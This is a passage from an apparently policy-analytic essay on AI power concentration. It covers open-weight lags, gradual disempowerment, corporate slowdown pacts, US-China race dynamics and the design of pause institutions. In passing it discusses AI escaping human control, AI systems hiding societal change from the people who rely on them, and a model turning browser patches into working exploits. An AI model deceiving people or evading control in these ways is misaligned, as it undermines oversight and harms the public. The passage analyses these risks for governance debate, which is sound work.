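AI surveillance mostly strengthens governments that already hold power, but an AI race could also give power to companies. Scher and colleagues expect the race to leave as few as one to ten people in control. That would require one developer to gain a permanent lead over all the others. Yet in late 2026 several companies had models of similar ability, and anyone could download a model that was only months behind the best. A critic of a pause can therefore argue that competition already prevents a monopoly without inspectors.

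### How a lead could become permanent

A technological lead normally shrinks because rivals copy what works and hire away staff. AI may be different because a company's best model can help build the next one. Suppose a company is four months ahead, and its newest model makes research three times as fast. If the company keeps that model to itself for a year, it makes three years of ordinary progress while its rival makes one. Its lead grows from four months to two years and four months.

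A rival that gets the same research AI four months later stays only four months behind, but those months matter more as progress speeds up. If ability doubles every *d* months and a rival trails by *g* months, the leader is 2^(*g*/*d*) times as capable as the rival. With a four-month lag, this gives:

| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times |
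| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

"Ability" here is a loose measure, such as the amount of research a company's AI can do in a day. Nobody knows how many times more ability a company would need to overpower its rivals, let alone a state. But even if a rival stays the same number of months behind, the gap in ability can widen rapidly.

Keeping up also takes chips and more money than most newcomers could raise. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

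Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, expects wealth to matter even more once AI can do most work. A billionaire who wants more human workers has to find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations are hard to run efficiently. But a company could make as many copies of an AI worker as it had the chips to run. Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she therefore expects a much faster feedback loop between money and the ability to get things done, although a shortage of chips would slow it.

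### How far behind the followers are

The leading companies' models had similar test scores in October 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second with 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi's weights within two weeks, and Willison noted that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the leaders.

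Scores like these go out of date quickly. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) cited Artificial Analysis's estimate that publishing Kimi's weights would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. By early December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

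Measuring the gap between open and closed models in time gives a steadier estimate. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. *How far behind are open models?* (May 2026) compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

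| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Average for the best open-weight models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Average for the best open-weight models | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
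| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

The private tests probably measure real ability better, since developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. All these figures also compare only released models. If the leading companies keep their best models private for three months, a four-month lag behind the public frontier is really a seven-month lag behind those companies' best models.

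Secrecy would slow the followers even more if they depend on the leaders' products. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and some people concluded that open-weight models could not keep up without it. 佘 points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after the American companies had strengthened their defences, and that Moonshot credits its previous model's gains to its own technical inventions. This is some evidence against total dependence, but Moonshot has an interest in claiming the credit, and it could have collected answers before the defences improved. If the accusation is largely true, a leader could slow many of its followers by not releasing its next model.

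There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that models now write most of the code at major AI companies (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). In September he said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Writing code is only part of research, which also involves deciding what to try and judging the results. Amodei says this speedup is starting across the industry, so if he is right, the most likely near-term result is several companies getting further ahead of everyone else. A single company could still win if it automated the rest of the research first.

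### Is control by one to ten people plausible?

The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. If two or three people made the final decisions at each, 8 to 12 people would already control most of the strongest AI. MIRI's number is therefore not absurd as a count of the people at the top. But these people run competing companies, and a rival can undercut any of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", but also says costs fall steeply once one can do a given task. A leader can therefore charge monopoly prices only for work that the followers' models can't yet do.

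The people at the top also need staff. In the same draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive training run. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5. Any of these people can refuse a task, resign or talk to the press. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the heads of the leading companies called for slower development in September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning.

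Ten people could end up in control only if AI replaced most of those researchers, one company outpaced the others, and governments let it happen. Scher and colleagues give reasons to think this is possible, but the evidence as of late 2026 better fits a small group of powerful companies, none of which can dictate to the rest. Such a group could still do great harm, but it would be easier to divide and regulate than a single ruler with unbeatable AI.

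A pause would stop any company from pulling far ahead, but it might also protect the companies that already lead. They could go on selling their existing models, while the MIRI draft would forbid newcomers to use even as much computation as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. No new company could legally catch up until better methods made smaller training runs good enough. Governments could limit prices and guarantee access, as they do with electricity networks, but a pause would not do that by itself. If only the leaders slowed down, however, Moonshot and others could catch up.

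### How people could lose power without a monopoly

Competition offers much less protection if ordinary people gradually lose their influence over every company and government. Hadshar first argues that employers and states now have to offer people something in return for their labour, because they need it and people can withhold it. If AI could do everything of economic value, most people would have nothing comparable to bargain with.

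Governments would also have less reason to care about their citizens if most tax revenue came from AI companies. Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of states that depend on oil revenue to be less accountable to their citizens. In the United States, a little over half of national income goes to workers. If the state taxed all income at the same rate and AI cut the workers' share to a tenth, about nine tenths of its revenue would come from the owners of businesses and machines.

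The comparison with oil also gives some grounds for hope, because Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials, while a government with advanced AI might not need people for any of these jobs.

Qureshi doubted that people in a country like the United States would give up political rights they had fought for. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep the vote. She imagined elections in which biased AI systems, run by large technology companies, help the parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what voters believe about questions such as whether AI systems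 deserve rights. Many voters go along with this because they are getting richer.

The strongest objection is that almost everyone would lose power in such a world, including many people who are powerful today, so they should unite to prevent it. Hadshar agrees that almost nobody wants this outcome, but she worries that the change could outpace courts and legislatures, which developed over centuries to deal with events at human speed. Wars or unemployment could distract people, and big investment profits could buy off members of the current elite. People would also rely on AI to follow what was happening, so whoever controlled it could hide the change from them. When Qureshi asked why people wouldn't distrust what an AI told them, Hadshar replied that people believe plenty of what they read on the internet. She added that obviously dishonest AI would be less dangerous because people might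 stop using it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that none of this requires anyone to seek power. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, consumers and citizens. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does people's ability to correct the system by voting or choosing what to buy. A company that keeps human staff for their own sake may lose to one that replaces them, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. Eventually, even the people nominally in charge could lose control. On this account, competition helps cause the problem, so adding more frontier developers would not solve it.

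Both arguments assume that AI will eventually be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, and that new jobs won't make up for the old ones. Hadshar calls her prediction "way more extreme than anything we've seen in the past". She also said that if AI never advanced beyond its December 2025 level, she would expect some companies to have a lot of influence but would not be very worried about extreme concentration. This makes the gradual route a better argument for a pause than surveillance is, because halting progress would leave people with most of their bargaining power. But a pause that ended before societies had found another way to keep that power would only postpone the loss.

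### Would wide access be a better remedy?

One way to prevent a few companies from keeping the best AI to themselves is to let everyone have it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the same paper by Anderljung and colleagues that Chau criticized. Howard compares a general AI model to a computer, which people can use for almost anything, so no developer can guarantee that every use will be safe. He wants governments to regulate harmful uses instead of the development of models. He argues that if only approved companies could hold the full models, the public would get only the products those companies chose to sell. Powerful insiders, and anyone who stole the weights, would then have far more capable tools than the people trying to defend themselves.

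The usual reply is that wide access spreads dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study of repairs to the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model GLM 5.3 turned these repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The owner of a closed model can suspend a customer who does this, but nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded. Defenders can use the same model, and a browser company can respond by delivering its repairs faster. Responding quickly would be much harder with an engineered virus, since a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

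Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares Howard's fear of concentrated power but takes this reply seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, so that it would be less dangerous for many people to have powerful AI. He also ran nine polls asking his Twitter followers whether they would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. The proposed monopolists included companies, governments and international bodies, and a majority chose the delay every time. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that dislike of monopoly can lead people to support a pause as well as to oppose one.

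Buterin considered such a delay himself in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He suggested that governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if stronger measures became necessary. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from three international bodies. Each authorisation would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. However, those who already owned the most chips would still have the most when the pause ended.

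Unequal access to chips also limits how much open-weight models can promote equality. A university with 16 H100 chips and a company with 100,000 can download the same model, but the company can run 6,250 times as many copies. Hadshar's proposals in the Qureshi interview therefore include wider access to computing power, along with frontier AI for legislatures, courts and investigative journalists. These groups could then check what companies and presidents were doing without developers having to make every dangerous model free to download.

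### When rivals agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of the competing companies appeared to agree on a slowdown of their own. Amodei published an essay that morning calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, had publicly supported him.

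Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and only the first of the three steps in his plan was a firm commitment. In that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, but for legal reasons they would need government help. The third step needed agreements with other countries. Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details still needed work.

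By November the evaluators had started work, and Amodei was proposing a law with "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The White House had meanwhile chosen self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and Basu describes its terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

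Some critics saw the slowdown as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic wanted to help set the speed of a race it was winning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

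Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they cite the public statements of 12 September and the July statement by employees of rival companies. The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer argued that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous.

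To win the suit, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and three executives publicly supporting a rival's essay is fairly weak evidence of one. But a detailed and binding pact, which would slow AI far more effectively than a few social media posts, would also be much easier to attack as a cartel. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver to begin its safety work.

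The worry about cartels is reasonable even if the executives are sincere. Companies that jointly decide how fast AI may improve are also deciding how hard they have to compete, and they could set limits that newcomers would struggle to meet. If Congress set the limits by law, the antitrust problem would not arise, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. But Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Each company could still slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers to the others.

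## Would a pause strengthen authoritarian states?

If democracies paused AI development and dictatorships did not, a dictatorship could end up with the strongest AI. Some people who are as afraid of AI tyranny as pause advocates therefore want democracies to stay ahead.

Amodei has argued for this since at least 2024, when he proposed an "entente" of democracies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, quotes the plan in a 2026 essay on restraining AI. The coalition would secure its supply of AI chips, develop AI quickly and block its rivals' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that non-democracies would eventually choose to join, but at first the coalition would hold back their AI development without their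 consent.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He argued that AI was too valuable to them, and he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop when nobody could enforce a deal. Semafor summarised the essay as saying that democracies therefore had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

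Amodei's argument also requires that a dictatorship's lead in AI would be disastrous for other countries. After an AI summit in Paris in 2025, Anthropic warned that authoritarian states might use AI "to establish global military dominance". China already uses AI to suppress unrest at home, but dominating other countries is much harder. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts this danger rather than demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

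Amodei has since come to support slowing AI development, but his views on China have changed much less. In September 2026, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also wanted to preserve the American lead and asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, still thought the plan would help Beijing.

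In December, Amodei said he would support a pause on frontier AI only if it were global and verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He doubted that such an agreement could last, and preferred national regulation, export controls on chips and limits on distillation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*). Anthropic had set much the same condition in June, when it said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (Philstar, 2026).

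### How restraint could cost democracies their lead

Carlsmith supports restraint, but he thinks people who worry about AI safety have often been "too unwilling to acknowledge the possibility of genuine trade-offs" on this question. He suspects that some of them consider permanent authoritarian rule trivial compared with extinction, and that others doubt anyone could control a superintelligence. He thinks neither view justifies ignoring the danger.

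The simplest way for democracies to lose their lead is to regulate their companies while autocracies don't. An international agreement could also give a lagging country time to catch up, especially if it cheats. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a pause, so catching up may take longer. Carlsmith thinks controls on chips could give a large coalition reasonable confidence in a pause for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

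Even an honest agreement could reveal valuable secrets, because someone has to decide whether each next step in AI development is safe enough to go ahead. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that keeps them secret from competitors. But if an American company had to convince an international body, and some of that body's staff were Chinese or secretly worked for China, the United States would have to assume that the company's methods would leak. If it also suspected China of running a secret project, it would expect every safety review to help that project.

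Governments could avoid this by sharing all their methods, but then the leading country would give up its lead in algorithms. They could also refuse to approve anything, but then nobody could resume development safely. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checks or a truly neutral evaluator might solve the problem, though nobody has shown that either would work.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead and leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. If an autocracy gained lasting dominance as a result, that would add to *e* in the earlier calculation, because the pause itself would have led to tyranny.

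### Could the United States slow down and stay ahead?

In August 2026, *America First* suggested that the United States might not need China's agreement, because no other country could produce a frontier model. Two months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took second place in Artificial Analysis's ranking. If the American lead consists only of better models, a long slowdown could easily use it up.

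In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at about ten. Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Anthropic also calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and says democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their lead in it.

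Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If four American companies split the country's computing power equally, each would have only a little more than twice as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

Parrack's argument is about slowing down, so it is less reassuring about a treaty like MIRI's. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on every training run would apply equally to a country with nine times as many chips. The United States could still run more copies of existing models, but it couldn't use its extra chips to train a much better one. An American who cares mainly about staying ahead therefore has good reason to prefer pacing to a treaty. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might be willing to give up the lead.

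### Tegmark's case against racing for democracy

Max Tegmark thinks the entente strategy is self-defeating and calls the competition to build superintelligence a "suicide race". If nobody can control superintelligence, a democracy that builds it first gains no advantage over a dictatorship, because both lose power to the AI.

He also argues that each government has reason to hold back even without a promise from the other. Neither American leaders nor the Chinese Communist Party would benefit from letting a company build something that could take power from them. Each could therefore ban uncontrollable AI at home to protect itself, and they would then share an interest in stopping everyone else. Tegmark says leaders haven't yet acted on this interest because a well-funded campaign has convinced them that developers will probably learn to control AI in time.

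One reader asked Tegmark what the United States should do if China clearly refused to cooperate and raced ahead. He repeated that racing would not be in China's interest. That is a good answer if Chinese leaders come to share his view of the danger, but it doesn't cover what to do if they don't. Another reader thought that both countries would agree to a pause if each could confirm that the other had stopped, but that a pause would be much harder to verify than a nuclear agreement.

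Tegmark's argument also depends heavily on the chance that somebody can control a superintelligence (*c* in the earlier calculation). If *c* is close to zero, winning the race is worthless. If it is one in four, a dictatorship that won would have a real chance of ruling permanently, and Amodei's fear makes sense. Weaker AI complicates the argument further, because a government that banned superintelligence could still want weaker AI to build better weapons than its rivals.

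MIRI's draft treaty would avoid the problem by binding both countries at once, so neither would have to stop while the other carried on. The Toda Peace Institute also thinks a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks this large and wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next major leap in AI.

A successful entente might be dangerous too. Carlsmith shares MIRI's worry about one dominant country or coalition imposing a halt on everyone else, and says the worry applies even to democracies.

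### Why each country might wait if the other does

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

In his example, a country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10%. Each country would also rather lead the resulting world than have its rival lead it. If both wait, the result is a compromise between the two.

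Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on these preferences, but a numerical example shows how they affect the choice. In this example, extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own country is worth 100, and a world led by the rival is worth 50. A compromise is worth 75, halfway between the last two. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the value of each outcome multiplied by the chance of surviving to see it.

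| Own choice | If the rival waits | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90% of 75 = 67.5 | 40% of 50 = 20 |
| Rush | 50% of 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 20 = 35 |

Waiting is better if the rival waits, because rushing would then add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction in return for a more favourable world, but rushing is better if the rival rushes. The rival can reason the same way, so both might wait or both might rush, depending on what each expects the other to do.

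The result also depends on how bad the rival's rule would be.

| Value of a world led by the rival | Chance that the rival will wait needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 80 | About 23% |
| 50 | About 46% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 10 | Waiting is never better |

Given these numbers, the choice between racing and waiting depends on how bad someone thinks life under a permanent dictatorship would be. Someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction should race, even if they are certain that the rival would wait. If they think it would be bad but bearable, they should wait, provided that inspections or other evidence make it likely enough that the rival will too. Amodei's demand for verification fits the second position well.

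Expectations can also become self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is each side's best choice only if the other cooperates, a government that publicly assumes its rival will cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported in July.

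Carlsmith adds that waiting might be best even when a rival rushes, if a second project added enough danger. Suppose that, if both countries rushed, each would build a superintelligence that might independently destroy humanity. If the chances of surviving the two machines were 50% and 40%, the chance of surviving both would be 20%. If the world that followed had an average value of 75, rushing would be worth 15, compared with 20 for waiting.

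All of this changes if one government doubts the danger. With the values in the first table, a government that put the risk from its own superintelligence below 25% would rush even if it knew its rival would wait and that waiting was perfectly safe. If it also expected to win the race, it wouldn't want a treaty at all. Better inspections would not help, because it would object even if it were sure the other side would comply. The more cautious country would then do better to rush as well, since rushing would give it 35 and waiting only 20. To get both countries to wait, someone would have to convince the doubter that the danger is real or make racing worse for it.

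### What Washington and Beijing have said

In 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, but neither offered to stop training more powerful models. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts thought the two presidents probably wouldn't agree to a slowdown at their September summit, and the presidents didn't agree to one.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). These could help the two countries share evidence of danger, but they don't limit AI training. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump wanted to leave regulation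 "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

American officials gave somewhat different reasons for not stopping. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the country's competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). That objection would be much weaker if China stopped too. Trump seems instead to doubt the danger, or to think existing law can handle it. A slowdown would also be expensive at home, since Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

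China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead, as Stan reported. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These reactions are good evidence that China dislikes a slowdown designed to keep it behind, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse a pause on equal terms, which nobody had offered it.

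In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also thinks China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He suggests that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and offer not to if both countries agree on pacing. Such a threat could influence even a government that doubts the danger, because it makes racing less attractive. But Chinese officials who already see talk of AI safety as a cover for containment might see the threat as further containment. Existing export controls already create this difficulty. They make an American slowdown less risky if talks fail, but they also give China more reason to suspect that the United States wants to win the race rather than stop it.

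## How much power would a pause institution hold?

If the United States and China agreed to a pause, how much power whoever ran it gained would depend on the job. Supporters of a pause have proposed both inspectors who count chips, who would control very little, and a laboratory with the sole right to build the next model, which would control a great deal.

Four designs cover most of the range. An inspectorate would only check whether countries were keeping their promises. A regulator would decide whether each new step in AI development was safe enough to go ahead. The MIRI draft would put a technical body under a council whose first members would be the United States and China. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised design, a single international laboratory with the sole right to build advanced AI.

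| | Inspectorate | National regulator | MIRI draft | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants exemptions? | The governments that wrote the treaty | The regulator | The technical body's head, unless Washington or Beijing objects | Nobody outside the laboratory could get one |
| Who sees secrets? | Inspectors, but ideally only how owners use their chips | The regulator's staff | The technical body, which tells the United States and China | The laboratory's own staff |
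| Who holds the strongest models? | Their present owners | The companies that build them | Their present owners | The laboratory |
| Who can use force? | Individual governments | The national government | Any member country, with a review afterwards | Not specified |
| Who can remove the officials? | Member governments | The national government or legislature | The United States and China, if both agree | Not specified |

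### Inspectors who approve nothing

An inspectorate could do its work without deciding anything about the future of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two governments could check where AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses. Locating the chips needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to check that nobody moved them.

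Finding out what the chips are doing without reading the owner's data is harder, but one promising method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but slow their connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers, but it could not usefully join thousands of other chips in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

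The export-control adviser looked for a way to detect only dangerous uses and couldn't find one. Slow connections would partly address this problem, because they would hinder forbidden training without revealing what customers did with existing models.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss fitting each AI chip with a secure processor that could check the chip's work against the owner's declaration without revealing the contents. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they discuss need years of research. Until those are ready, inspectors would often need more physical access instead, so a hastily created inspectorate would probably be more intrusive than one governments had prepared for.

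Two countries might not need an institution. Under nuclear treaties signed in 1987 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, and the second treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But this becomes unwieldy as more countries join, because each pair needs its own arrangement. Ten countries would need 45 arrangements, and 190 would need almost 18,000.

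An inspectorate can report violations but can't punish them, and it can't lift the limits when they are no longer necessary. It would suit the fixed-term suspension of large training runs that Bostrom discusses, but a pause meant to last until AI is safe would also need somebody to decide when that was.

### Why approving AI can turn into controlling it

Carlsmith calls that decision "green-lighting", and he thinks a national regulator could make it without controlling AI itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any or limiting their manufacture to one company. Under a similar system for AI, a company could be required to submit a safety case before taking a potentially dangerous step. This is a detailed, evidence-based argument that the step would not cause a catastrophe. The regulator would review it and approve or reject the step.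 Carlsmith accepts that this power is worrying in itself, but governments already have it over drugs, reactors and many other technologies.

Between rival states, he sees no "neutral third party to do the job", because each state would expect the examiners to leak its methods. The United States and China could pool their methods, but they would then in effect be running a joint project, and whoever approved its next step would also control the result. Alternatively, one country could become powerful enough to decide for everyone, including about its own AI. Neither arrangement would keep the separation that makes the aviation regulator fairly harmless.

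A pure halt avoids this problem but provides no way to restart development. Some of its supporters would put off deciding how to restart until the situation is stable, or until scientists and the public broadly agree. Carlsmith thinks this is a mistake because he doubts that a halt would last for decades. Governments change, some countries may never join, and secret research on algorithms is very hard to detect. If the halt collapsed before anyone had worked out how to approve safe projects, the race would resume with no one to oversee it.

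He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of AI ability, and standards that officials could adjust, for example if secret projects were catching up. This is sensible, but it gives the officials much more discretion than an inspector has. They would have to judge both how safe a model is and whether waiting another year would do more good than harm.

That judgement could be political, because it would depend on whose survival an official prioritised. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%, and an average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, an official who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would keep waiting as long as each extra year cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, while one who cared only about people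 alive today would want a cut of more than about 0.75 points.

If the first year of a pause cut the risk by 2 points and each later year cut it by half as much as the year before, the official concerned with people alive today would end the pause after two years, and the other would end it after five. They could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about when to end the pause, and no safety test could settle the disagreement.

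### A council with two members

The MIRI draft would mainly impose a halt, but its officials could approve a good deal of work. Its Executive Council would set policy and the budget and appoint a director-general to run the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The United States and China would have to agree on every council decision, and either could veto any action by the technical body.

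The director-general would still have considerable power. He or she could exempt activities that seemed safe, including training runs above the ban's usual limit, unless Washington or Beijing objected. In urgent cases, the director-general could also change the training limits, the number of chips that counts as a monitored cluster, and the boundaries of forbidden research without prior approval. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. During that time, one official could make an experiment illegal across the member countries, if their laws followed the change automatically.

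The technical body would have to pass all the information it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues partly avoid the problem Carlsmith raises about secrets by banning the work that would produce the most valuable ones. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer could not try a new one at that scale until officials added it. The arrangement is also one-sided, since a French company would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized run, but no French inspector would have to approve an American or Chinese one.

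The council would not build AI. The strongest general models would probably be those companies had trained before the treaty, and countries would have no right to one another's models. The draft allows different checks at different sites, partly because armies and intelligence agencies may not want monitoring of their data centres. Scher and colleagues say inspectors would still have to make sure nobody was doing dangerous work there. If those checks were weak, the result would resemble the moratorium that worries Bostrom, in which the armed forces end up with the most advanced AI.

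Any member country could use force, including cyberattacks and military strikes, against a project trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to publish its reasons, avoid using the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government, and stop once the danger was over. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. Since the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own attack. Either country could also block surprise inspections of its own sites, because the council has to approve each one.

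The double veto therefore protects the United States and China from each other but does little to protect anyone else from the two of them. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a conference every three years, but only the council could change the treaty.

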